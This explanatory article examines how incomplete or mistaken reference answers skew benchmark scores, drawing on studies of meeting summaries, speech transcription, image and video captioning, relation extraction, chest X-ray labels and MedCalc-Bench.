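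Zhong and colleagues think the most plausible cause is that the briefing lists are coarse and omit many of the names, dates and figures that come up. Human review of the company meeting lists can't explain the gap by itself, because the council lists weren't reviewed in this way and the summaries scored just as well. However, the models may have made more mistakes on the briefings, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. They propose testing it with denser lists and a different summary prompt, separately and together.

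The differences between the models also fit the algebra for incomplete references. Across all meetings, GPT-5.1 wrote the most detailed summaries, with about 40 claims each. It covered 94% of the reference items but had the lowest accuracy, 55%. GPT-4.1 mini wrote about 28 claims per summary, covered 80% of the items and had the highest accuracy, 58%. But the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant, and longer summaries may also contain more real mistakes.

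In a second evaluation using the same references, the tool DeepEval had a judge model rate how faithful each summary was as a whole, rather than check individual claims. For the press briefings, the three models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, and GPT-5.1 came first instead of last. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the judge was also different (GPT-4.1 mini, itself one of the models under test). But the change in ranking means that these references don't establish which model describes the briefings most accurately.

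The most extreme gap was one meeting's empty reference list, which left summaries nothing to match. Excluding that meeting raised every model's average scores by less than one point and didn't change the models' ranking.

### Correcting transcripts against the recording

A listener can check a reference transcript against the audio word by word. For *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis did this with parts of two public datasets, VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) and Earnings22 (company earnings calls). It dropped a third dataset, AMI (recorded meetings), because the transcripts had so many errors that correcting them would have required many judgement calls.

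One VoxPopuli transcript is 16 words long, beginning "Mr President, I have another complaint" and ending "it is not secret". In the recording, the speaker first says "Thank you" and later says "it's" instead of "it is". If a model transcribes the speech exactly, scoring it against the original reference counts two added words ("Thank you"), one substitution ("it's" for "it") and one dropped word ("is"). Those four errors in 16 words give the model a word error rate of 25%, even though it made no mistakes.

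Benchmarks usually run both texts through a normaliser first, a program that removes differences in formatting. A common one expands "it's" to "it is", which leaves two errors and an error rate of 12.5%. A normaliser can't add the missing "Thank you" to the reference, because someone has to listen to the recording to find it. A model that leaves out those two words gets a perfect score against the original reference, but has an error rate of 11% against the corrected one (two missing words out of 18).

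After the corrections, word error rates fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22, but the change varied a lot between models. On VoxPopuli, the rate fell by 5.4 points for Rev AI and 5.1 for Whisper Large v3 but rose by 1.4 for Google's Chirp 2, so Rev AI gained 6.8 points relative to Chirp 2. On Earnings22, every model's rate fell, and Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash had the largest drop, at 7.7 points. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why Chirp 2's rate rose on VoxPopuli, but the model may tend to tidy speech in the same way as the original transcripts.

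Some of the corrections fixed plain mistakes, such as "third counties" for "third countries", but others changed the transcription style. The reviewers restored repeated words and kept the speakers' grammatical slips, but they deleted fragments such as "evac-" before "evacuate" because it is often unclear how to write them. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes the original Earnings22 transcripts as verbatim, a style that includes stutters. A model that left out "evac-" would have been counted as making an error under the old reference but not under the new one, though neither reference is wrong. The average drops of 3.5 and 5.6 points therefore reflect both real errors in the transcripts and changes of style, and Artificial Analysis does not report the two separately.

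### When both transcripts are right

Stuttered speech makes it possible to isolate the effect of transcription style. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 speech recognisers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. Each clip has a verbatim transcript and an "intended" one without the repetitions. One speaker says "you're you're you're a bully", and the intended version is "you're a bully". A model that outputs all five words has an error rate of 0% against the verbatim transcript but 67% against the intended one, because it has two extra words against a three-word reference. A model that outputs the short version has an error rate of 0% against the intended transcript but 40% against the verbatim one, because it is missing two of the five words.

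Which one is better depends on the purpose. Someone dictating an article wants the short version, while a speech therapist needs the repetitions. The same six recognisers took the top six places on both references, but in a different order:

| Model | Error rate, intended | Rank | Error rate, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
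| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 3 | 28.30% | 6 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.60% | 4 | 25.49% | 4 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | 30.75% | 6 | 28.10% | 5 |

NVIDIA's CTC model ranks first of 11 at verbatim transcription but only fifth at intended transcription. Toyin and colleagues think the models' designs explain this. Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already produced, so they tend to leave out repetitions. A CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment and tends to keep them. NVIDIA trained its models on mostly the same data, and they still show the same general pattern, so differences in training data probably aren't the whole explanation.

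Even the intended transcript allows more than one correct answer. Whisper wrote "20 percent environmental" where the reference has "twenty percent environmental", so one of the three words was counted as an error. The researchers used a normaliser that adjusts only punctuation and capital letters, because a more thorough one might have removed the repetitions they wanted to measure.

McNamara and colleagues at the transcription company Rev tried accepting both verbatim and lightly edited wording. They took 16 hours of podcasts with verbatim transcripts, ordered a second, lightly edited set from Rev's own transcribers, and merged each pair into a single reference. Where the two versions differ, a model can match either one.

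In March 2024, OpenAI's speech recogniser had an error rate of 11.21% against the verbatim transcripts, 9.62% against the edited ones and 5.45% against the merged reference, which contains both versions. Some drop is expected, because under perfect alignment a model's merged score can't be worse than the better of its two separate scores. The drop was this large because the model's output followed the verbatim version in some passages and the edited version in others. Using rules to remove filler words, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" from the texts helped much less, and the rate against the verbatim transcripts was still 9.23%.

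The choice of transcript style also determined which company's system looked better. Rev's recogniser, in its verbatim setting, had a lower error rate than OpenAI's on the verbatim transcripts (8.03% against 11.21%) but a higher one on the edited transcripts (12.33% against 9.62%). On the merged reference they were almost equal, at 5.43% for Rev and 5.45% for OpenAI. McNamara and colleagues note that the comparison is probably slightly biased towards Rev, because the same pool of transcribers contributed to both its model and the references.

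A merged reference can also be too lenient. It accepts combinations of passages that no human transcriber wrote, including some that nobody would say. If one of the two transcripts contains a real mistake, such as "counties" for "countries", a model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

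## Are correct details missing from the reference counted as errors?

A caption covers only a small part of a picture. If a model correctly describes something the caption leaves out, many benchmarks count the extra detail as an error, often as a hallucination.

### Objects in image captions

A widely used measure of this kind is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers introduced in 2018 to count the objects that captioning models make up. It uses COCO photographs, in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. A program scores each caption in three steps:

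1. It finds the words in the caption that name one of these kinds of object.
2. It checks which of those objects COCO's human annotations list for the photograph.
3. It flags every object that the caption mentions and the annotations lack.

CHAIR then reports the share of mentioned objects that it flagged, and the share of sentences that contain at least one flagged object.

Suppose the annotations for a photograph list only a person and a laptop, and a model writes, "A man types on the keyboard of his laptop at a table, with a glass of orange juice beside him." The program finds five objects (person, keyboard, laptop, table and orange) and flags the three that aren't in the annotations, so the hallucination rate is 60%. But the keyboard and the table are in the picture, and the caption mentions orange juice, not an orange.

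Feng and colleagues checked CHAIR by hand in 2024 and found both kinds of mistake. They used LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, to caption 500 random COCO photographs, and more than 55% of CHAIR's hallucination flags were unjustified. At that rate, if CHAIR flags 20 of every 100 objects a model mentions, fewer than 9 of those 20 are really made up, though CHAIR may also have missed some.

Some of these mistakes come from poor text processing rather than thin annotations. The program found a passenger in a caption about seats for passengers, a car in a caption that mentioned there were no cars, and a bowl in "toilet bowl". Feng and colleagues don't report how many mistakes came from each cause, so the share due to objects missing from the annotations, such as a laptop's keyboard or a small traffic light, could be well below 55%.

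Objects missing from the reference are a bigger problem for detailed captions. In a separate test on 500 photographs, Feng and colleagues found that models mention smaller and smaller objects as a caption goes on. Annotators often leave out small objects, so CHAIR is likely to count more correct details as hallucinations near the end of a long caption. This complicates earlier findings that hallucinations cluster there.

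Some of those late hallucinations are real, though. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but only four when the researchers hid the first sentence of its caption. The error apparently came from its earlier wording, which included "several". Feng and colleagues also had an interest in defending long captions, because their paper proposes a method for writing them.

### Objects without a box

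COCO's object labels have gaps too. An object detection model draws a box around each object and names it. If it finds a real bicycle that nobody labelled, the scoring program counts a false positive. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known datasets. Annotators first marked every possible object, then drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts later reviewed 500 or 600 images from each dataset and counted the visible objects that the old and new labels had missed.

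| Dataset | Labelled objects, old | Labelled objects, new | Share missed, old | Share missed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI, but these figures overstate how many objects the original annotators missed. COCO sometimes has a single box for a whole group, and KITTI marks some areas as "don't care", so part of the increase comes from a change in labelling convention. Many of the other missing objects are small or hard to identify. Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes in COCO, but only 2,685 after restricting the count to objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators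 could identify with confidence. In KITTI, the same restriction cut the number from 22,710 to 961.

The models' scores changed under the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same, so the missing boxes seem to affect most detectors similarly. Missing details are less likely to affect captioning models equally, because those models differ a lot in how many details they mention.

### Yes/no questions about objects

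A missing box matters less if a benchmark tests only whether a kind of object is present. If the annotators labelled one person and missed ten others, the reference answer to "Is there a person in the image?" is still "yes".

POPE, a standard hallucination test from 2023, asks whether particular objects appear in a photograph. Its most common version uses 500 COCO photographs, each with at least three labelled objects, and asks six questions about each photograph. The reference answer is "yes" for the three questions about labelled objects and "no" for the three about objects missing from the photograph's COCO labels.

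POPE has three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random set picks them at random, and the popular set uses the most common objects in the dataset. The adversarial set uses the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a chair when there is a table. A model is more likely to say that these objects are present when they aren't, but they are also more likely to be in the picture without a label.

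*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the answers against all 500 photographs. Two people agreed on whether each object was present, absent or too ambiguous to decide.

| Reference answer in POPE | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in all three sets) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

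The wrong "no" answers come from objects the annotators missed, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. These wrong answers make up only 1.7% of the "no" items. Wrong "yes" answers are much more common, at 9.3%, and most come from mislabelled objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli.

Distortions are therefore a bigger problem than omissions in POPE. The ambiguous items include teddy bears, which COCO's annotators labelled as bears only some of the time.

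Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous items and scored 17 models again. POPE's main measure is the F1 of a model's "yes" answers. Averaged over the three sets, the ranking changed considerably. These are some of the largest movements, along with two models that stayed near the top:

| Model | "Yes" answers, POPE | F1, POPE | Rank | F1, RePOPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
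| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% | 4 | 91.1% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

The two models that fell furthest in this table answered "yes" most often, so they matched more of the wrong "yes" references. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" less often and seemed to miss 254 of the 1,500 labelled objects. On the corrected test it missed about 78. So in at least 175 of its apparent misses, the object wasn't there or the reviewers couldn't decide whether it was. The new ranking reflects both the corrected answers and the removed items, and Neuhaus and Hein don't separate the two effects.

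The corrections also revealed hallucinations that were scored as correct under the old labels. In the random set, most models had almost twice as many false positives under the new labels. For example, InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111.

The corrections changed the ranking but hardly changed how saturated POPE is, meaning how close the scores are to the maximum. Many models still answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" items correctly, and the gap between the first and last of the 17 models grew only from 4.4 to 6.0 points. Because correcting the answer key doesn't make the questions harder, Neuhaus and Hein recommend using POPE alongside tests with harder "no" questions.

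### Event lists for videos

A video contains much more than a photograph, so a short reference leaves out more. The example of the man whose gestures the judge treated as hallucinations came from VideoRefer-Bench, which tests descriptions of selected objects in videos. *Describe Anything* reports that its model often gave correct details that the benchmark's captions lacked.

However, the paper supports this with only one example and doesn't count such cases. It also shows the model making real mistakes on other inputs, such as describing a frog-shaped slipper as a frog. We therefore don't know how much of the model's low hallucination score comes from references that leave out details.

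*video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in its scoring. The test has 483 videos with captions written by people. GPT-4o split each caption into a list of events, and people then corrected the lists. GPT-3.5 compares a model's caption with the list, without access to the video. A listed event counts as missing if the caption leaves it out, and as a hallucination if the caption describes it incorrectly. Any event in the caption that isn't on the list also counts as a hallucination. The missing rate and hallucination rate are these counts divided by the number of events on the list.

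Suppose the list has 20 events. A caption describes 18 of them correctly and adds 5 true events that the list lacks. Its missing rate is 10% and its hallucination rate is 25%, although it contains no mistakes. Deleting those 5 events would reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

Tang and colleagues also used these rates for training. They generated pairs of captions for each training video and trained the model to prefer the caption with the lower total of the two rates. In the example above, this would favour the caption without the five true events. The total on the test set fell from 50.7% for the starting model to 22.9% for the finished one. Part of this improvement could come from the model learning which events the references tend to include.

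But when GPT-4o answered questions about videos using only captions, it also got 65.9% right with the finished model's captions, compared with 64.3% with captions it wrote itself. This is good evidence that the finished model's captions cover a lot, but weaker evidence that everything in them is true.

Short captions can score well if only the hallucination rate is considered. In a comparison in *Omni-Captioner*, VideoLLaMA 2 has the lowest rate on this test, 8.9%, but its short captions miss 56.8% of the events. Short captions don't always have a low rate, though, as an earlier model, video-SALMONN, misses 52.1% of the events and still has a hallucination rate of 26.6%.

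The judge may also apply the rule less strictly than its instructions require. *Omni-Captioner* trained a model on captions averaging 1,125 words per short video, and that model had a hallucination rate of only 10.9%. If its test captions were nearly that long, a strict judge would probably have found many more events missing from the reference lists, unless those lists were just as detailed.

Some evidence suggests the test still ranks models sensibly. *Omni-Captioner* compared its scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the raters judged how detailed the captions were, not whether every statement was true. A high correlation across models of very different quality is also weak evidence that the test can rank similar models correctly.

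The rule was still in use in October 2026. *OmniCapBench*, which has 786 videos, uses its precision score to penalise hallucinations. In one example, a person is operating a leaf blower, and the reference mentions a blue and white plaid shirt, blue jeans and brown work boots. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both add work gloves with orange accents, and each gets 3 out of 5 for precision. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus adds protective eyewear and gets 2.

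The paper calls the eyewear a hallucination. It may well be one, since the same description has light-coloured trousers where the reference has blue jeans. But the reference mentions neither gloves nor eyewear, so it can't show whether either is real.

The benchmark's results also show that high precision alone can be weak evidence of a good description. MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model, has the highest precision for scene descriptions, 76.3%, but its recall is only 20.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same precision, 75.6%, and a recall of 51.8%. *OmniCapBench* also reports recall so that models don't rank first just for being terse.

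Some papers, including *Omni-Captioner* and *OACap*, acknowledge this problem in their own evaluations. *OmniCapBench* acknowledges only that predictions and annotations don't always correspond one to one. For example, a model might split an action into three parts where the reference describes it as one. Tang and colleagues don't discuss the problem in their limitations section, which concerns question answering.

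### Relations missing from a knowledge base

The best measurement of this effect comes from relation extraction, a text task in which a model reads a document and lists the relations between people, places and other entities. Each relation is a triple, such as a song, "producer" and the producer's name. DocRED, a popular benchmark for this task, uses 5,053 Wikipedia articles. Each article has about 20 entities on average, and there are 96 kinds of relation, which makes about 38,000 possible triples per article, far too many for people to check.

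DocRED therefore gave annotators a short list of candidate triples for each article. On average, 19.9 came from Wikidata, an online knowledge base, and 7.8 came from an early extraction model trained on articles that a program had matched with Wikidata. The annotators read the article and removed any triples it didn't support, which left an average of 12.5. They were never asked about relations that neither source had suggested, and the benchmark treats every triple outside the final list as false.

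One article, about Taylor Swift's song "I Knew You Were Trouble", names both Max Martin and Shellback as producers, but Wikidata listed only Martin, and so does DocRED. A model that correctly lists Shellback as a producer loses precision.

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used three newer models to suggest missing triples for 4,053 of the articles. Two annotators checked each suggestion against the text, and a third settled disagreements. The 1,000 evaluation articles went through this process twice. The researchers also added triples that follow logically from others. For example, if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true.

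In the evaluation articles, the average number of triples rose from 12.3 to 34.7, so about 64.6% had been missing. About 30% of the additions came from the logical rules. The true share of missing triples may be higher, because the new key still depends on model suggestions, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may still lack some relations.

F1 rose by 13 to 14 points for the four models they tested, and by similar amounts when the models had extra training data. But the researchers had retrained the models on the revised labels, so the improvement comes from better training as well as a better key. Their results for one model, KD-DocRE, make it possible to separate the two:

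| Labels for training | Labels for scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 64.6% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Original | Revised | 92.1% | 32.1% | 47.6% |
| Revised | Revised | 89.8% | 69.4% | 78.3% |

The first row comes from the development articles and the other two from the test articles, but the model's F1 on the original labels was the same for both sets of articles. With the training labels unchanged, scoring against the revised key raises precision from 64.6% to 92.1%. Roughly three quarters of the triples counted as false under the original key were therefore correct.

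But F1 falls by more than 16 points, because the original key also omitted many relations that the model missed. The incomplete key had made the model's precision look lower than it was and its recall look much higher. Only retraining on the fuller labels brings F1 up to 78.3%.

The original key contained about 35% of the triples in the revised key, but about 70% of the correct triples this model produced (64.6 divided by 92.1). The coverage formula predicts this difference for a model that has learned what the reference tends to contain, and this model had trained on labels with the same gaps. A model that listed relations more evenly would have lost more precision.

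Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of missing labels by deleting some. They removed 30% of the relations from both the training and the test data of Re-TACRED, a corrected dataset of single sentences, and F1 fell from 90.9% to 68.5%. When the task included only pairs with a known relation, so that the model just had to name it, the same deletion lowered F1 by only 0.3 points. The drop therefore comes from treating real relations as absent. As in the main experiment, it reflects both worse training and a worse answer key.

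### How much of the extra detail is true?

A grader that ignores details outside the reference also lets made-up ones through, which is a risk with long captions. *Omni-Captioner* found that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions get longer, they capture more of the details in a recording, but a larger share of the details they mention is wrong. Thin references can explain some of CHAIR's results but not this one, because the measure in *Omni-Captioner* counts a detail as wrong only if the caption misstates it. Correct extra details therefore don't add to the error rate.

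However, a more detailed caption doesn't necessarily contain more mistakes, so a grader can't assume that the longer of two captions is less accurate. The same paper describes a system that repeatedly questions other models about a recording and cross-checks their answers. With more rounds of questions, the system captured more details and its hallucination rate fell, levelling off after about five or six rounds.

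Extra detail can also be true but irrelevant. *Describe Anything* is about describing a selected region of an image, so a description of a sofa cushion shouldn't mention a dog elsewhere in the photograph. According to the paper, other models built for this task often add irrelevant background, speculation or hallucinations when asked for longer descriptions. A rule that accepts anything visible in the image would give credit for the irrelevant background.

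*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, argues that models can be much briefer without losing much accuracy. The company trained small vision-language models on concise, correct data. Its 4-billion-parameter model produced about 30 tokens per response, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B. Across 20 tests, it answered 69.1% of questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-4B answered 70.4% correctly. The paper also cites research showing that longer captions contain more hallucinations, because models rely more on their own text and less on the image as they write. Citing other work, it argues that models can improve their CHAIR results by changing only how much they write.

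These results support brevity in answers to questions, but much of Qwen3.5-4B's extra length is step-by-step reasoning, not descriptive detail. Precision on DetailCaps, a benchmark that compares detailed image captions with reference captions, is more relevant to descriptions. A concise model can have higher precision there because it makes up fewer details, or because it mentions fewer true details that the references lack. Distinguishing between these explanations requires checking the reference captions, and the statements they don't support, against the images.

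## How accurate are labels extracted from medical reports and records?

A radiology report is a kind of caption. The radiologist writes down what matters to the doctor who asked for the image and leaves out much of the rest. Most large chest X-ray datasets take their labels from these reports. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, has 224,316 X-rays, and MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, has 377,110. Paying radiologists to label that many images would be very expensive, so the builders used a program to extract labels from the reports in 14 categories, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or "no finding". A model tested on these labels is given the image, but its answers are scored against what the program extracted from the radiologist's report.

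### Two steps, two kinds of loss

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, measured the loss of accuracy at each step from image to label on 1,000 chest X-ray studies. One group of radiologists looked only at the images and another read only the reports. The researchers then ran the CheXpert labelling program on the same reports.

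| Finding | Seen on images | Found in reports | Precision and recall, reports against images | Found by program | Precision and recall, program against report readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 72%, 67% | 726 | 81%, 86% |
| Enlarged heart | 121 | 37 | 35%, 11% | 240 | 13%, 86% |
| Consolidation (filled lung tissue) | 143 | 257 | 36%, 63% | 291 | 59%, 67% |
| Foreign body or device | 186 | 81 | 98%, 43% | 131 | 24%, 38% |

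The radiologists who wrote the reports left out most of the enlarged hearts. The image readers saw 121, but the report readers found only about 13 of those in the reports. The program then marked 240 studies as having an enlarged heart, but the report readers agreed on only about 31 of them. The paper doesn't explain why the program added the other 200 or so.

When reports are wrong about devices such as catheters, it is almost always because they leave them out. If a report mentioned a device, the image readers nearly always saw it too, but the reports mentioned fewer than half of the visible devices.

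Two radiologists reviewed selected disagreements between images and reports. In the overwhelming majority, the original radiologist had written only about findings relevant to the reason for the X-ray. Reports often left out signs of ongoing treatment, changes due to age and anything that looked the same as on the previous X-ray. Olatunji and colleagues call these "non-actionable findings".

However, the study doesn't measure how often two radiologists would disagree about the same image. Some of the loss at the first step must come from such disagreement, especially over borderline findings. The paper estimates that the program's labels represent 55.6% of the findings on the images. This figure appears to be the recall of the first step multiplied by the F1 of the second, so it isn't a direct comparison.

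### Why do report readers and image readers disagree?

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists' labels for chest X-rays with labels taken from the written reports, using the 500 studies in CheXpert's test set. Five radiologists labelled each image, and the researchers used the majority label. Another radiologist labelled the "impression", the short summary in each report, without seeing the images. Across eight common categories, the average F1 between the two sets of labels was 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how the researchers treated uncertain statements.

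F1 is the same whichever set of labels is used as the reference. So if a model labelled every image exactly as the five radiologists did and was scored against the report labels, its F1 would be at most 0.46 for enlarged hearts and 0.71 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

When the two labels disagree, which one is more often positive depends on the finding. For enlarged hearts, the image label was positive and the report label negative in 101 studies, and the reverse was true in 15. Intensive care patients have many X-rays in a row, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed.

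For pleural effusion, 65 studies were labeled positive from the report but negative from the image, and 11 were the reverse. Radiologists writing reports can see earlier X-rays and the patient's history. They may write "decreased pulmonary edema" (less fluid in the lungs) after comparing a new X-ray with an earlier one, but the remaining fluid may be too faint to identify from the new X-ray alone. The reference label then depends on information the model doesn't receive, as with the Ferrari in LoCoMo.

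Some disagreements come from the labelling instructions. The report reader marked only the most specific condition and left broader ones blank, while the image readers judged each condition separately. An enlarged heart is one form of "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the central part of the chest. In 223 studies, the image readers marked this broader condition as present but the report label was negative. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instructions are the cause, but the rule can explain at most 65 of these disagreements, because their counts imply that the report reader marked an enlarged heart in no more than 65 studies. Many of the other 158 or more are probably omissions.

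The report reader also missed findings that appeared only outside the report's impression section. Other discrepancies came from mistakes or from different thresholds for calling a finding present.

Reports draw on more than the image, so when the two kinds of label disagree, the one made from the image isn't necessarily right. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* that the two contain different clinical information and that researchers should justify which they use. They had two radiologists label 650 studies from a Cambridge hospital twice, once from the images alone and once from the reports alone, and they also labelled 735 images from MIMIC-CXR. Switching between the two kinds of label changed both the scores and the ranking of models. For some conditions, the best model under one set of labels did badly under the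 other. Labels made from the X-ray are the fairer test, though, of whether a model can read an X-ray.

### How silence becomes a negative label

The CheXpert program labels each condition "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" based on what the report states, or "blank" if the report doesn't mention it. Most scoring needs a yes or no, so researchers usually turn "blank" into "negative". A report that doesn't mention the heart then counts as evidence that the heart is a normal size.

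This would do little harm if radiologists mentioned nearly everything they saw. For some findings they come close, but for others they don't. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared CheXpert reports with radiologists' own labels of the images. Their results and the two earlier studies give these shares of visible findings that the report labels lacked:

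| Finding | Olatunji and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Kobayashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 89% of 121 | 67% of 151 | 44% of 32 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | not measured | 49% of 153 | 38% of 55 |
| Pleural effusion | not measured | 11% of 104 | 11% of 142 |

The exact figures vary, partly because the samples differ and Jain and colleagues used only the impression. But the three findings rank in the same order in the two studies that cover them all, and the figures for pleural effusion are close.

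Suppose a model's findings exactly match those of the five radiologists on the 500 CheXpert studies. It would report 151 enlarged hearts, but 101 of them would be false positives according to the report labels, giving it a precision of 33%. A second model that had learned to predict when a radiologist will mention the heart could get a perfect score by reporting only the enlarged hearts in the reports, although it would miss two thirds of those on the images.

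Training on the same reports encourages the second kind of behaviour, because a model that learns to imitate radiologists' reports also learns to leave out what radiologists leave out. Kobayashi and colleagues describe how this happens even when a model learns by comparing two versions of a report, one with a finding and one without. If the original report doesn't mention the finding, standard training treats the version without it as better, even when the finding is clearly visible.

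Their method treats an unmentioned finding as unlabelled. It averages the penalty for reporting a finding over all the images, then uses an estimate of how common the finding is to subtract the part of that penalty that comes from images where the finding is present. The researchers found that this consistently improved detection. But the mathematics relies on radiologists being equally likely to mention every case within each narrowly defined subtype. That is doubtful for enlarged hearts, which radiologists are less likely to mention in intensive care.

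### When the program misreads the report

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists check labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The sample was small, with 120 images from each dataset and 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%. For CheXpert, the figures were 49% and 50%.

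Agreement was highest for "no finding", at 75% to 85%. It was 15% to 45% for pneumonia and 20% to 40% for pneumothorax (air around the lung). With 20 images per label, one image changes these figures by five points. The sample also gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, so the overall figures don't estimate the share of wrong labels in either dataset.

The researchers then checked the reports for the disputed images. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologists' answer in 64 of 70 cases and the dataset's label in 5. The results for MIMIC-CXR were similar, so most of these errors came from the program. For example, one report found "no definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled it as pneumonia.

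This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues, who found that the program did about as well as a radiologist reading the same summaries. The program had an average F1 of 0.54 against the image labels, within the radiologist's range of 0.47 to 0.56. On that evidence, most of the accuracy was lost by the time the report was written.

The way Rafferty and Rajan chose their images probably explains much of the difference. Five of their six labels are diseases or abnormalities, so for 100 of the 120 images in each dataset, the radiologists were checking something the program had marked as present. They could easily find false alarms this way, but they could easily find abnormalities missing from the labels only in the 20 "no finding" images, where they disagreed with 15% to 25% of the labels.

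Rafferty and Rajan also report that the two radiologists disagreed on whether to accept the label for about 20% of the images, although their other counts imply about 29% for MIMIC-CXR. Part of the apparent error is therefore uncertainty about what the image shows.

### How MedCalc-Bench computes its reference answers

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's case notes and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of having to return to hospital. Its reference answers use a handful of numbers in place of the report. The original 2024 version has 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items, based on published case reports and 55 popular calculators.

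*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the builders of a clinical benchmark made its reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched each patient's notes to suitable calculators. GPT-4 then extracted the facts that each calculator needs, and a Python script calculated a score from those facts.

The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk of readmission. A man is admitted as an emergency and stays in hospital for four days. He has diabetes, which gives him 2 on an index of other illnesses, and he has visited the emergency department twice in the past six months. The language model extracts these four facts, and the script assigns 4 points for the length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for the diabetes and 2 for the emergency department visits, for a total of 11. The evaluated model gets the full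 notes and has to reach the same total. For most numerical answers, the benchmark accepts anything within 5% of the reference.

A script calculates the reference answer from the extracted facts, so one wrong fact can ruin it. One item asks for the anion gap, a measure of the balance of salts in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The notes give no albumin level, but GPT-4 entered 17.1, the patient's haemoglobin level. The script starts from an uncorrected gap of 30, subtracts 32.75 for the supposed albumin level, and arrives at −2.75. A model that correctly replies that the albumin level is missing gets no marks.

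Ye and colleagues also found that some questions don't fit the patient, such as one that asks for a correction for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low. Some scripts are wrong too, including one for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, that counts a value twice. Neither kind of error is caused by information lost in extraction, and the paper doesn't report how many errors of each kind there are. MedCalc-Bench is therefore good evidence about the whole labeling method but weaker evidence about lossy extraction alone.

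### How the Stanford-led audit worked

The audit had three phases:

1. **Reviewing the old answers.** Five separate runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each test item. They could search the web and see the notes, the reference answer and the facts GPT-4 had extracted. If at least four runs judged the reference clinically wrong, the audit flagged it. This happened for 279 of the 1,047 items, or 26.6%. A physician checked seven of the flagged items and agreed with all seven criticisms.
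2. **Calculating new answers.** Another five runs of the same model saw only the notes and the question. They could search for the correct formula, run code and reply that the score couldn't be calculated. The researchers accepted an answer if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was very close.
3. **Asking physicians.** Three physicians calculated the scores for 50 items on which the old and new answers disagreed most. One physician handled each item, in most cases without seeing either answer.

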